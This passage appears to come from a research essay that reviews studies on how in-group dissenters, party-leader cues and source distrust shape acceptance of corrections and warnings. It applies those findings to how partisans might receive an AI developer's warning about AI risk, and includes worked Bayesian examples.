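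The effect faded quickly. Among attentive participants who read the Republican correction and answered again about a week later, rejection of the rumor fell from 68% to 58%, close to the level in the group that had read nothing. Berinsky suggests this happens because a correction has to repeat the rumor, and people later remember the familiar claim better than the reasons to doubt it. He found a similar decline over a month in a second experiment with 1,000 people.

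In *The Hazards of Correcting Myths About Health Care Reform*, Nyhan, Reifler and Ubel (2013) found that correcting the same rumor without a Republican dissenter made Palin's politically knowledgeable supporters more likely to believe it. Isakson's comment also dismissed the claim on Palin's website, but Berinsky did not report results for her supporters separately, so the results do not show that a Republican messenger would have prevented this effect.

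### Republicans who vouched for the 2020 election

The legitimacy of the 2020 election is a harder test than a rumor about a health care law because Donald Trump, the leader of the Republican Party, has insisted that he won. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) describes doubt about elections as a "central and enduring component" of Republican identity. In a survey after the 2020 vote, 64% of Republicans lacked confidence in its fairness, compared with 11% of Democrats.

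Clayton and Willer (2023), in *Endorsements from Republican politicians can increase confidence in U.S. elections*, showed 2,101 Republican voters either real statements by Republican politicians defending the election result, comparable statements by Democrats, or nothing about the election. The Republicans quoted included former president George W. Bush, Senator Susan Collins and Trump's former attorney general William Barr. Voters who saw the Republican statements were five percentage points more likely to call the election legitimate than those in the other two groups. *Why the January 6 hearings could be a game changer* (Clayton and Willer, 2022) reports that they were also six points more likely to trust the electoral system.

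Clayton and Willer included Democrats who made the same case, and the results suggest that the speaker's party matters as well as the argument. Voters who saw the Republican statements also thought that a larger share of Republican leaders accepted the result, and that belief was correlated with their own views. A dissenter may persuade partly by showing that there are other dissenters. However, Clayton and Willer did not vary beliefs about party leaders separately, so they can't be sure that those beliefs changed voters' own views.

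They also looked for a penalty and found that the statements did not make Republican voters like the party any less. But that result doesn't show whether voters penalized the speaker, who is the one at risk of expulsion. A voter could like the Republican Party as much as before and still decide that Susan Collins doesn't belong in it.

Carey, Fogarty and colleagues ran a larger test on about 3,760 Americans shortly before the 2022 midterm elections (*Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility*, 2025). One group read about Republican judges and officials who had rejected Trump's claims of fraud. Among Republicans in that group, 43.8% said that Joe Biden was the rightful winner, compared with 32.5% of Republicans who read unrelated material. This 11-point gain is large for a few minutes of reading. The correction also had a larger effect on Republicans and Trump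 supporters than on other participants, though many of the others already accepted the result, so their belief in it could not rise much.

Another group read about security procedures for the coming election, along with a warning to expect false claims. Carey and colleagues call this "prebunking" because it is meant to correct false claims before people hear them. It used information from a federal agency and no dissenters, yet it raised the share of Republicans who accepted Biden's victory to 38.5%, an increase about half as large as the one produced by the Republican judges and officials. Across six measures, each approach did better than the other on one, and the other four showed no clear difference.

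The experiment also had no version in which Democrats presented the same evidence as the Republican judges. So part of the 11-point gain may have come from the evidence, which included court decisions, rather than from the presenters' party.

Carey and colleagues questioned the same people again in December and January. With one exception, they could no longer detect effects from the Republican sources. But the later estimates were still in the expected direction and did not differ measurably from the original ones. The effects may have faded, or they may have been too small to detect after many participants had dropped out.

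In Brazil, the same researchers tested statements by allies of Jair Bolsonaro, the president who had lost the 2022 election and claimed that the voting machines were insecure. The study had 2,949 participants, according to Pesquisa FAPESP. Among the third who felt most warmly toward Bolsonaro, confidence in the election was 28.5% after they read his allies' statements, compared with 20.0% in the control group. Across the whole sample, however, the statements did not change beliefs about how common fraud was. Prebunking did change those beliefs and was more effective overall. One of the four articles in the version with Bolsonaro's allies quoted neutral election observers instead, which makes the comparison slightly imprecise.

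Corrections about elections sometimes fail with the people they are meant to persuade. In *They See Dead People (Voting)*, Holman and Lay (2019) tested corrections of claims about voter fraud in 2016, and the corrections seem to have failed with Republicans. *The Effects of Unsubstantiated Claims of Voter Fraud on Confidence in Elections*, by Berlinski, Doyle and colleagues, gives a clearer case. Fraud claims lowered people's confidence, and fact-checks did not measurably restore it. But those fact-checks came from mainstream sources, so the result does not show that corrections from in-group dissenters fail.

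### Dissent in an advertising campaign

Survey participants have to look at the message, which they could skip in ordinary life. Two field studies therefore give a better idea of what dissenters can achieve in practice.

Larsen, Ryan and colleagues made a 27-second advertisement from television clips of Trump recommending the COVID-19 vaccine. By October 2021, refusing the vaccine had become common among Republicans, so his recommendation went against what many of his supporters believed. The researchers randomly chose counties from those with low vaccination rates and spent almost $100,000 showing the advertisement there on YouTube. It reached six million people, often playing before Fox News clips.

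*Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues* (Larsen, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the advertisement led to 103 additional vaccinations in the average county that received it. Over 1,014 counties, that is about 104,000 people, or roughly one for every dollar spent. The estimate is very uncertain, though. If the advertisement had done nothing, there would still have been about a 10% chance of seeing an increase at least this large. The result was also weaker when the researchers gave more weight to counties with larger populations.

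The researchers also did not run a similar advertisement with a different speaker. They acknowledge that they may simply have made a good advertisement, and that one without a politician might have worked as well. They chose Trump because 40% of unvaccinated Republicans in their survey had a great deal of confidence in his advice about the vaccine, while 23% had that much confidence in their own doctor's advice.

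The advertisement seemed to have a larger effect in counties where Trump's support was strong than in those where it was overwhelming. The estimated effect was about 259 vaccinations larger in counties where he had won less than 69.4% of the vote than in the rest. Loyalty to Trump alone should have produced the opposite pattern. Larsen and colleagues suggest that people in the most conservative places faced more pressure from neighbors to refuse the vaccine. Around the same time, crowds of Trump's supporters booed when he recommended it.

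Survey experiments give more reason for caution. *Endorsements vs. information* (Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2020 experiment in which 14,946 people said whether they would take a hypothetical vaccine. Adding that Trump endorsed it reduced willingness by 9 points on average. The endorsement made strong Republicans somewhat more willing and Democrats less willing.

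His endorsement was hardly dissent at that point, since he was promoting the vaccine program himself. In the spring of 2021, the researchers tested endorsements by Trump and several other public figures on 7,249 unvaccinated people. On average, these endorsements had no effect or made people less willing to get vaccinated. That doesn't necessarily contradict the YouTube result, which is weak enough to be compatible with a very small effect.

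Democrats' reaction to Trump in 2020 also limits what one can conclude from their reaction to Isakson. In both cases, a Republican said something that many Democrats already believed. Isakson corrected his own side, which gave Democrats a reason to think he was sincere. Trump had an election to win and could take credit for a vaccine, so Democrats could easily attribute his endorsement to self-interest.

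In the other field study, *Shifting Republican Views on Climate Change through Targeted Advertising* (2021), Goldberg, Gustafson and colleagues tested a month of online videos. The campaign targeted conservative voters in two competitive congressional districts, according to Scimex's *Clue Republicans in on climate change with the carrot, not stick*. The speakers included a retired Air Force general, who talked about military bases at risk from rising seas, and Bob Inglis, a former Republican congressman. BusinessLIVE's *Republicans fighting climate change shape into a faction* (2021) says their view of the danger "borders on heresy" for many conservative hardliners.

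*Tailored messaging increases understanding of climate change in Republicans* (2021) reports that, in a survey of 1,600 people, Republicans' understanding of climate change rose by several percentage points. This is useful evidence that dissent can work outside a survey experiment, but the campaign chose both its speakers and its arguments to suit conservatives. For example, Inglis told viewers that climate solutions need not mean bigger government. A liberal who made the same argument might also have persuaded some of those viewers.

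Republican primary voters in South Carolina had already voted Inglis out of Congress in 2010, after he called for action on climate change and angered them in other ways. Although he had lost the support of the Republicans who knew him best, he could later help to persuade Republicans elsewhere, many of whom had probably never heard of him.

### Why groups tolerate some critics and punish others

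Social psychologists have studied both reactions outside politics. In the harsh one, which they call the black sheep effect, people judge an unlikable member of their own group more severely than an equally unlikable outsider.

*The "Black Sheep Effect"* (Marques, Yzerbyt and Leyens, 1988) showed that people can judge a bad member of their own group more harshly than a bad outsider. Belgian students judged likable and unlikable students who were either Belgian or North African. They rated the likable Belgians above the likable North Africans, but the unlikable Belgians below the unlikable North Africans. The usual explanation is that a bad member, unlike a bad outsider, embarrasses the rest of the group. In another of the paper's experiments, the effect appeared only when the behavior mattered to the group's identity.

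The gentler reaction is what Matthew Hornsey and his colleagues named the intergroup sensitivity effect. People are less defensive about criticism of their group when it comes from another member than when the same criticism comes from an outsider. In *Criticizing Groups from the Inside and the Outside* (Hornsey and Imani, 2004), Australians responded less defensively to criticism of their country from a fellow Australian than from a foreigner. Foreigners who had lived in Australia were received no better than those who had not, so the insider's advantage did not seem to come from knowing the country. Participants were more likely to think the insider meant the criticism constructively.

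These two effects can be reconciled if listeners' reactions depend on whether they think the critic cares about the group. As long as they think so, they will tolerate criticism they would resent from an outsider. Once they decide the critic is disloyal, membership makes the offense worse. This explanation is an inference, because neither experiment required participants to decide whether the same person was loyal or disloyal.

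Neither experiment quite tests whether a group expels members who break ranks. The Belgian students disliked some of their fellow Belgians but presumably still counted them as Belgian. Nationality is hard to revoke, but no official document proves that someone is a conservative, so a political group can change its mind about who belongs.

### Losing the label "conservative"

In *Trump and the Shifting Meaning of "Conservative"*, political scientists Dan Hopkins and Hans Noel (2022) found that something like this happened to Republican senators who opposed Trump. In three surveys during 2016, they showed party activists (people who volunteer for campaigns, donate money or work for politicians) the names of two senators at a time and asked which was more conservative or more liberal. The activists made 9,030 such comparisons.

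Counting how often each senator "won" would be unfair to anyone whose name happened to appear beside very conservative colleagues. Hopkins and Noel therefore used the Bradley-Terry method, which also works for ranking sports teams that have played different opponents. In its standard form, each senator gets a positive score, and the scores predict the result of each comparison:

probability that A looks more conservative than B = A's score / (A's score + B's score)

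If A has a score of 0.6 and B has 0.2, for example, activists should choose A in 75% of comparisons. The method finds the scores that best fit all the answers. Hopkins and Noel then compared these scores with DW-NOMINATE, which scores members of Congress from liberal to conservative based on their votes.

Activists' perceptions of how conservative senators were generally matched the senators' voting records, but activists saw senators who opposed Trump as less conservative than their votes implied. Jeff Flake and Ben Sasse had voting records about as conservative as Ted Cruz's, yet activists considered them much more moderate. Jeff Sessions, the first senator to endorse Trump, seemed more conservative to activists than his record implied. These differences appeared before Trump had held any office.

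YouGov's *How Trump has redefined conservatism* reports similar results from another survey, of 1,110 activists in April 2021. Activists placed Sasse, Mitt Romney and Patrick Toomey among the more liberal Republicans. Toomey had become known in 2004 for running to the right of a moderate senator, but he had recently voted to convict Trump in his second impeachment trial. Activists rated Trump as more conservative than all but 10 of the 114 politicians in the survey, even though he had supported higher taxes on the wealthy and promised to protect Social Security and Medicare.

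This is good evidence that activists changed how they classified dissenters, but it doesn't show exactly why. Hopkins and Noel could not assign senators at random to support or oppose Trump, and those who opposed him may have differed in other ways that activists noticed. Roll-call votes are also an imperfect record of senators' beliefs, since they cover only the questions that reach the floor. Many activists didn't know the less famous senators and skipped 40% of the comparisons in 2016. Unfamiliar senators tended to be placed near the middle, which could make some look more moderate than they were, but this is unlikely to explain Romney's placement because he was well known as a former presidential nominee.

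The activists judged how conservative each politician was, not whether Romney was still a Republican or whether they would believe a warning from him. Hopkins and Noel think the meaning of "conservative" itself was changing, so an activist could reclassify Romney without feeling hostile toward him. Still, dissent is much less surprising when it comes from someone who no longer seems conservative.

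Ordinary Republican voters may have followed the same path. Good Authority (2024) reports that Trump won 21% of "very conservative" Iowa caucus participants in 2016 and 60% in 2024. Some of them had probably changed their minds about Trump, but his share may also have risen because people changed whether they called themselves very conservative.

### What decides between persuasion and expulsion?

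Groups may tolerate dissent until it touches a core loyalty. In the experiment with Belgian students, participants disliked bad members only when the behavior mattered to their identity. This supports the idea, though the experiment measured liking rather than persuasion. The election experiments are harder to explain this way. If doubt about elections is central to being a Republican, speakers who defended the 2020 result should have failed, but they moved opinion by 5 to 11 points.

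One explanation is that the core loyalty was to Trump. Republicans could accept that Biden had won without turning against Trump, whereas Romney and Toomey had voted to remove or punish him. That loyalty would also explain why Trump could depart from conservative positions on taxes and still look conservative. This is an inference, because none of these researchers ran a proper test, in which the same politician would dissent once on a central question and once on a minor one.

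A leader's denunciation could matter even more, because it tells members that the dissenter no longer belongs. Most participants in the election experiments would have known that Trump disagreed with the claim, so his disagreement alone was not enough to cancel the effect. But the researchers did not show them Trump attacking the speakers. Hopkins and Noel's results fit the idea that people lose their label when a leader denounces them, but Trump attacked many of the senators who opposed him, so the surveys can't separate the effect of his attacks from the effect of the opposition itself. It takes other experiments to show how people respond when they hear a message and a leader's objection together.

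Secure membership should also help a speaker persuade the group. Hornsey and Imani compared insiders with outsiders, but not secure members with doubtful ones. No Republican's membership was more secure than Trump's in 2021. He recommended the vaccine, heard some boos and remained the leader of the party, while the advertisement based on his words had a small and uncertain effect. His secure position protected him more than it helped spread his message, but one unusual politician is weak evidence for a general rule.

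Activists placed Susan Collins to the left of some Democratic senators, so her standing as a Republican was about as insecure as a sitting Republican senator's can be. Yet a set of statements that included hers persuaded Republican voters in Clayton and Willer's study. They tested the statements together, so hers might have helped, made no difference, or done harm. Collins may also have seemed more reliably Republican to ordinary voters than to activists, who pay closer attention.

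An AI developer that listeners associate with the other party could still benefit if politicians from their own party vouched for its warning. The experiments suggest that this would help at first, especially if several politicians did it, but opponents of the warning would have a strong motive to question whether those politicians still belonged to the party.

One-off experiments measure that risk poorly because participants read the dissenter's words and answer questions before a party leader, a television host or a friend can call the speaker a traitor. The later surveys by Berinsky and by Carey and colleagues allowed time for such replies, and the effects did seem to weaken, but ordinary forgetting would produce the same result. Researchers could separate the two explanations by showing everyone the same dissenter, letting only half of them see the speaker denounced, and asking everyone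 a week later whether they believe the claim and whether they still consider the speaker one of their own.

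## Does a party leader's opposition cancel a persuasive message?

A party leader's opposition usually lowers support for a position, but the best evidence suggests that a persuasive message still raises support by about as much as it would without that opposition. Political scientists call information about where a party or its leader stands a party cue. A strong cue can lower support by more than the message raises it, leaving people further from the message's position than they started. Much of the apparent conflict among researchers comes from treating a message that the cue outweighs as one that people ignore.

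### Students who followed their party

The best-known evidence for the pessimistic view comes from *Party Over Policy* (2003), in which Geoffrey Cohen, a psychologist then at Yale, gave students an invented newspaper report about a state welfare plan. The generous version paid almost $800 a month to a family with one child, plus full medical insurance, food stamps and two years of college tuition. The stringent version paid $250 a month, offered no food stamps and cut families off for good after 18 months. No real American program was more generous than the first or harsher than the second.

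The report said either that 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans supported the plan, or the reverse. It also quoted a politician from each party. The table shows the students' average support on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Plan and supporting party | Liberal students | Conservative students |
|---|---|---|
| Generous, Democrats | 5.22 | 2.38 |
| Stringent, Democrats | 5.70 | 3.00 |
| Generous, Republicans | 3.75 | 6.13 |
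| Stringent, Republicans | 2.55 | 4.86 |

Both groups supported whatever their party supported. Conservatives gave their highest rating to the lavish plan when Republicans backed it. Yet the students said they were influenced most by the details of the plan and their own philosophy of government, and least by the views of the typical Democrat or Republican.

In a later experiment in the series, conservative students who learned the parties' positions remembered as many details as those who didn't, and reported reading just as carefully. In another, 49 liberal students read about a job-training program and wrote an editorial about it, which they believed would help inform public policy. Without party information, 76% supported the program. Of those who learned that Democrats opposed it, 71% wrote against it. These students were also more likely to describe the program unflatteringly, for example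 as providing menial work.

That change in description could be motivated reasoning, but a liberal who hears that Democrats oppose a jobs program might reasonably suspect that the jobs are bad.

Cohen also found, without having predicted it, that each party was more persuasive when it took the unexpected side. He suggests this may be partly because people trust speakers who go against their apparent interests. But the table supports this mainly for the students' own party. Liberals preferred the generous Republican plan to the stringent one, but they tend to prefer generous welfare anyway. Conservatives' enthusiasm for the generous Republican plan is harder to explain without some advantage for surprise, and it resembles the advantage of in-group dissenters.

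### When the parties are far apart

In *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation* (2013), James Druckman, Erik Peterson and Rune Slothuus looked more directly at the strength of arguments. They asked Americans about oil and gas drilling and about the DREAM Act, a bill to give legal status to some immigrants who had arrived as children. Participants read arguments on both sides, some strong and some weak. Some read nothing about the parties. Others read which side each party took and that the parties were either fairly close together or far apart.

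Participants tended to side with the stronger argument when the parties seemed close, even if it opposed their own party. When the parties seemed far apart, they followed their party even when it had the weaker argument, and they felt more confident in their opinions.

This is better evidence than Cohen's that a cue can weaken an argument, because the same strong argument persuaded participants in one political setting but not in another. However, participants had also read at least one argument for their own party's side. That may have made the unwelcome argument easier to reject by giving them a respectable reason to do so, as Kunda's account of motivated reasoning would predict.

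### Outweighed or canceled?

Suppose half of a leader's supporters favor a new safety rule. A message for the rule raises support by 6 points, and news that the leader opposes the rule lowers support by 20. The table shows what support would be if the leader's opposition only outweighed the message, and if it canceled the message. The numbers are illustrative.

| What supporters hear | Support if the cue outweighs the message | Support if the cue cancels the message |
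|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% |
| The message | 56% | 56% |
| The leader's opposition | 30% | 30% |
| Both | 36% | 30% |

In both columns, the leader's opposition has a larger effect than the message. Support falls from 50% to 36% with the message, but would have fallen to 30% without it. A pollster who saw only the drop to 36% might conclude that the message had failed or even backfired.

The gap between the parties can be just as misleading. If the message raises support in the other party from 60% to 66% and no leader there comments, the gap grows from 10 points to 30. The message still raised support by 6 points in both parties, and the leader's opposition caused the entire increase in the gap.

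Researchers can write the four situations as one equation:

support = starting level + message effect + cue effect + interaction

The interaction is the effect of receiving both the message and the cue, minus the sum of their separate effects. It is zero in the middle column and −6 points in the right-hand one. An experiment needs all four rows to estimate it.

One of Cohen's most striking results does not establish that party cues made a policy's content irrelevant. In his second experiment, liberal students without party information rated the generous plan 4.75 and the stringent plan 3.31. When Republicans supported the generous plan and Democrats supported the stringent one, the ratings became 3.20 and 5.00. Students could still have preferred generosity by 1.44 points and given these ratings if the party cues lowered the generous plan's rating by 1.55 points and raised the stringent plan's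 by 1.69.

His first experiment tested every combination of plan and party, with mixed results. When their own party opposed the plan, liberals still preferred the generous version by 1.20 points, and conservatives preferred the stringent version by 0.62. These preferences disappeared or even reversed when their own party supported the plan. With only about nine students per group, none of these differences is reliable enough to settle the question.

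### Twenty-four issues and two leaders

In September 2021, Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand (2023) ran a survey experiment with more than 5,000 Americans who had voted for Trump or Biden in 2020. Each participant gave an opinion on five of 24 issues, including tariffs on Chinese imports, assisted suicide and the death penalty. Before answering, participants saw their party leader's position, a message with arguments and evidence against that position, both, or neither.

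Rand and Tappin give the example of waterboarding in *Have we become too partisan to be swayed?*, published by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy. Some Trump voters read a paragraph citing a 2014 Senate report's finding that such techniques rarely produced reliable intelligence. Some of these voters also learned that Trump had endorsed them.

The leader's position moved opinion toward the leader, often by more than the message moved it the other way. But Tappin and his colleagues found that the message had a similar effect whether or not people knew their leader disagreed. They had expected the leader's cue to make people less receptive. According to MIT Sloan's *Americans are more receptive to counter-partisan messages than previously thought* (2023), the pattern was consistent across issues, demographic groups and types of cue.

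The experiment is strong evidence because it collected more than 20,000 opinions on many issues, whereas Cohen tested dozens of students' opinions about welfare. Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, independently reanalyzed its data and reached the same conclusion. That makes an error in the analysis unlikely, although a reanalysis can't show whether new participants or different messages would give the same result.

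Participants seem to have treated the leader's view and the arguments as separate pieces of evidence, each with its own likelihood ratio in Bayes' theorem. If someone starts at even odds, and a good argument multiplies those odds by 1.5 while a trusted leader's opposition multiplies them by 0.5, the odds end at 0.75 to 1, a probability of about 43%. The argument still helped, because the leader's opposition alone would have lowered the probability to 33%.

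MIT Sloan goes further and concludes that cues work because they contain useful information, not because of blind loyalty. That doesn't follow from the lack of an interaction. Trump voters could move toward Trump's position purely out of loyalty and also move toward the evidence on its merits, and the results would be the same. The experiment counts against the idea that loyalty stops people from weighing evidence, but loyalty could still affect their opinions.

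Afrouzi, Arteaga and Weisburst (2022) provide somewhat better support for the informational explanation. They compared responses to the same message from different sources and found that leaders persuaded people when the message was unexpected and the source seemed reliable. Loyalty alone could explain why surprise mattered, since loyal followers would already have adopted their leader's known positions. It is harder to see why blind followers would care about reliability.

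### Moving in parallel

Parallel updating happens when opposed groups receive the same evidence and change their views in the same direction by similar amounts, so the gap between them stays about the same. The political scientist Alexander Coppock argues in his book *Persuasion in Parallel* that this is the usual response to political information. He also worked on the COVID-19 experiments by Baxter-King and colleagues, which tested information, official guidance and endorsements by politicians.

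In one of those experiments, Democrats and Republicans differed widely in their support for a policy, but a message persuaded them about equally. In September 2021, the researchers asked about 33,000 Americans who should wear masks in indoor public places. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was recommending that everyone do so. On a seven-point scale from strong Democrat to strong Republican, support for that policy fell by 5.3 points with each step toward the Republican end, after adjusting for demographics and worry about the virus, so the two ends were about 32 points apart. Labeling the policy as the CDC's recommendation raised support by 1.5 points, with no detectable difference by party.

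The effect was larger in June, when the CDC was recommending masks only for unvaccinated people. The label raised support for that policy by 6 points, again with no party difference. In late 2022, information about boosters and a likely winter surge made vaccinated people about 8 points more willing to get a booster, with similar increases across party groups.

Baxter-King and colleagues call responses "parallel" even when a message affects neither party, so the term can sound more encouraging than it is. The evidence also varies in precision. The two mask experiments were large enough to rule out a difference of more than 5 points between the parties' responses, but in two of the five information experiments, the researchers couldn't rule out a difference of 10 points.

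### How often do messages backfire?

Backlash would be worse than indifference, because a developer's warning would then reduce concern about AI. The idea of backlash became popular after Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported in 2010 that a correction about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq made conservatives more likely to believe the weapons had existed. The later correction of the "death panels" rumor also backfired with some of Palin's supporters.

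Larger studies have mostly failed to find backlash, where contrary information strengthens the belief it challenges. *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2019) tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people, and none backfired. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2020) reported three experiments, on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty, and found no backlash even in conditions chosen because theory predicted it. Backlash may still happen in particular groups on particular questions, but it isn't the normal reaction to an unwelcome fact.

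Endorsements, by contrast, can cause backlash in the strict sense. In a spring 2021 test by Baxter-King and colleagues, Biden's endorsement reduced unvaccinated people's willingness to get the COVID-19 vaccine by 9.7 points, and Obama's reduced it by 10.9. However, the people who were still unvaccinated by then were an unusual group, and even the Democrats among them reacted badly. An endorsement also gives people a name to react to but little or no new evidence about the vaccine.

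### Politicians and experts in seven countries

The effect of the name also appears outside the United States. In *Politicians polarize and experts depolarize public support for COVID-19 management policies*, Flores, Cole and colleagues (2022) surveyed 12,955 people in Brazil, Israel, Italy, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States in August 2020. Participants read one of two plans for managing the pandemic. One emphasized public health, with an 18-month lockdown, and the other emphasized economic recovery, with a six-month lockdown. The researchers attributed the plan to liberal politicians, conservative politicians, a coalition of both or nonpartisan experts.

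In all seven countries, people supported the same plan more when it came from politicians on their own side than from the other side. Plans from experts and coalitions had broader support and divided people less. Participants generally trusted the experts and felt warmly toward them, much as they did toward their own politicians. Americans were not unusually polarized, which makes it harder to blame the pattern on the two-party system or partisan American media.

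Flores and colleagues varied the source but not the evidence, so their experiment can't show whether an unwelcome source makes people discount a good argument, or what happens when politicians turn against an expert. Anthony Fauci, a senior government scientist during the pandemic, is a suggestive case. In October 2020, Baxter-King and colleagues found that his endorsement raised willingness to take a vaccine by 5.5 points, with no clear difference by party. By April 2021, after Trump had begun criticizing him strongly, the estimated effect was slightly negative and not statistically significant.

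Fauci may have lost influence because of the attacks, but the second experiment included only people who had not yet been vaccinated, and they may have been harder to persuade. The comparison doesn't separate these explanations, though it does show why a favorable result for an expert may not last.

### Why the results differ

Druckman and his colleagues found that party polarization made strong arguments less persuasive, while Tappin and his colleagues found that a leader's opposition left persuasive messages about as effective as before. Distinguishing between outweighing a message and canceling its effect resolves only some of this conflict.

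The simplest explanation may be that the cues differed in strength. Tappin and his colleagues told people where Trump or Biden stood but didn't give the leader's reasons. MIT Sloan acknowledges that in real life such positions often come with justifications and talking points from partisan media. Druckman and his colleagues gave people competing arguments and emphasized how far apart the parties were. Cohen included quotations from politicians, but they can't fully explain his results. When he repeated the test without quotations on 29 liberal students, Democratic opposition still reduced support for the generous plan from 5.20 to 4.07.

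People may also rely on their party when information about a policy is vague. NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) describes two large experiments by Ryan McKay and a colleague that tested this. Giving American adults clear policy details weakened the influence of party cues, but prompting them to think harder did not. The size of the effect varied by issue. The results suggest that people follow their party partly because they lack information, and that urging them to think harder won't help much.

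Cohen's results fit this explanation poorly. His welfare plans were detailed, and in one version of the job-training experiment he gave students scientific evidence that the program worked. They recognized the evidence as strong even when Democrats opposed the program, but it made no detectable difference to their support. But his samples were so small that he could easily have missed a moderate effect.

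Prior knowledge also complicates the experiment by Tappin and his colleagues. Many participants who saw no cue presumably knew where Trump stood on border restrictions. If knowing his position had already made them resistant to the message, the cue would add little resistance, and the experiment would understate the interaction. Prior knowledge can't explain everything, though, because the cues did change opinions, so some participants must have learned something new from them.

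Surveys also make people read messages that they might otherwise avoid. A participant reads the leader's view and the opposing evidence once each, whereas a voter may hear the leader every day and never come across the evidence. So even if a message keeps its full effect on everyone who hears it, its effect on the public may be small because too few of the leader's supporters hear it. Party cues also seem to work outside surveys. Nemčok, Wass and Vesa, in *Partisan Influence on Policy Preferences in Retrenching the Welfare State*, found that Finnish voters' policy preferences shifted in response to welfare reforms that their preferred parties initiated.

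### Attacking the speaker instead of the position

Other research suggests that people can consider the other party's views even when it still matters to them who is speaking. *Updating amidst Disagreement* reports that partisans who knew their own party's view still considered the other party's position when they could give their policy views on a continuous scale.

Most people know little about solar geoengineering, the idea of cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight. *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* describes a 2025 experiment on the topic that compared messengers from a participant's own party with messengers from the other party. On scales from 0 to 10, Republicans trusted a fellow Republican 1.03 points more than a Democrat, but their support for geoengineering was only 0.37 points higher when the messenger was a Republican. Among Democrats,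 the differences were 1.26 points in trust and 0.41 in support.

Party therefore affected trust in the messenger about three times as much as support for the technology. This is mildly encouraging for anyone trying to persuade people in the other party, because much of the distrust didn't carry over to the technology. The distrust would matter more for a costly signal than for an argument about sunlight, which people can assess without believing in the speaker's good faith.

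Research on AI chatbots points to the same weakness. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), chatbots instructed to argue for conservative or liberal positions moved people toward whichever side they argued, so a political slant evidently doesn't prevent persuasion. But chatbots can be less persuasive when people are aware of the slant, according to *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026).

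A leader can exploit that awareness by attacking the speaker, whereas Tappin and his colleagues tested simple disagreement. If Trump only rejects an AI slowdown, as he has, his supporters may still treat a developer's pause as some evidence of danger. They have much less reason to do so if he convinces them that the pause was a publicity stunt or a favor to Democrats.

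## Is the rejection driven by identity or by ordinary distrust?

Usually nobody can tell, because most experiments that researchers cite as evidence of identity-protective cognition would give much the same results if people distrusted certain sources for sensible reasons. A few better-designed experiments do detect a political motive to reach particular conclusions, but it is modest and doesn't appear everywhere the theory might predict.

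Identity and ordinary distrust are hard to separate as explanations because anyone who thinks a claim unlikely has a good reason to trust its source less. If a neighbor reports a tiger in the garden rather than a fox, people will start to doubt his reliability, even though they have no group loyalty at stake.

### How two reasonable listeners fall out over a source

Suppose a company is either honest or dishonest. An honest company warns of a danger if and only if the danger is real. A dishonest one always warns, perhaps because alarm attracts investors. Two listeners, a believer and a skeptic, each give the company a 50% chance of being honest. Before any warning, the believer thinks the danger is 80% likely to be real, and the skeptic thinks it is 10% likely.

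Call the listener's prior belief in the danger p, and the prior chance that the company is honest h. If the danger is real, both kinds of company warn, so a warning is certain. If it isn't, only a dishonest company warns, and the chance of that is 1 − h. The overall chance of hearing a warning is therefore p + (1 − p)(1 − h), and Bayes' theorem gives:

belief in the danger after the warning = p / [p + (1 − p)(1 − h)]

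The listener also learns something about the company. An honest company warns only when the danger is real, so the chance that the company is honest and also warns is h × p. Dividing by the same overall chance gives:

belief in the company's honesty after the warning = hp / [p + (1 − p)(1 − h)]

For the believer, the overall chance of a warning is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. For the skeptic, it is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55.

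| | Believer | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| Danger is real, before the warning | 80% | 10% |
| Danger is real, after the warning | 89% | 18% |
| Company is honest, before the warning | 50% | 50% |
| Company is honest, after the warning | 44% | 9% |

Both listeners become more worried, and the warning has the same likelihood ratio for each, 1 / (1 − h) = 2, so they update in parallel. But they no longer agree about whether the company is honest. The warning multiplies the odds that it is honest by p, which barely changes the believer's opinion of the company but leaves the skeptic almost sure that it is dishonest.

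Even if listeners wanted only to be right, a poll the next day would find that those who doubted the danger now trusted the company far less than those who feared it. Identity protection would produce the same pattern.

The disagreement also carries over to new questions. Suppose the same company warns of a second, unrelated danger, which both listeners think is 50% likely. The believer's estimate rises to 64% and the skeptic's only to 52%, because they had already reached different conclusions about the company.

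It can be reasonable to dismiss a company's alarms but accept its reassurances, even though this looks like a double standard. A skeptic who does so may just think the company exaggerates danger. If the company announced that there was no danger, both listeners would believe it, since a company that dishonestly exaggerates danger would never say so.

The model is crude. It assumes that an honest company is always right, whereas real companies can be sincere and mistaken. It also takes the listeners' starting beliefs as given, although group loyalty may have helped form them.

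### Why the standard experiments can't settle it

In *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) criticize two common designs for this reason. In one, researchers describe identical methods but switch the conclusion. The experiment in which the same climate scientist called the risk either high or uncertain resembles this design. In the other, researchers present identical information but switch the party that endorses it, much as Cohen did with his welfare plans.

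Random assignment shows that the conclusion or the party label caused the difference in people's answers, but not why. Switching a scientist's conclusion changes both how welcome and how plausible it is to a reader, and either change could lower the reader's opinion of the scientist. To attribute the difference to identity protection, researchers have to assume that the switch affected nothing else that matters to people's reasoning. Tappin and colleagues point out that this assumption often fails.

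James Druckman and Mary McGrath reached a similar conclusion about research on global warming in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation* (2019). They found the evidence equally consistent with two explanations of the partisan divide. People may reject new information that contradicts what they already believe, which is a popular explanation, or they may try to form accurate beliefs but disagree about which evidence is credible. A communicator may therefore need to find evidence the audience considers credible, rather than overcome a refusal to consider evidence at all.

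Kahan grants part of the criticism. In a blog post on what he calls the “Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm”, he writes that people who don't change their minds, or don't converge after seeing the same evidence, aren't necessarily engaging in motivated reasoning, because strong prior beliefs would have the same effect.

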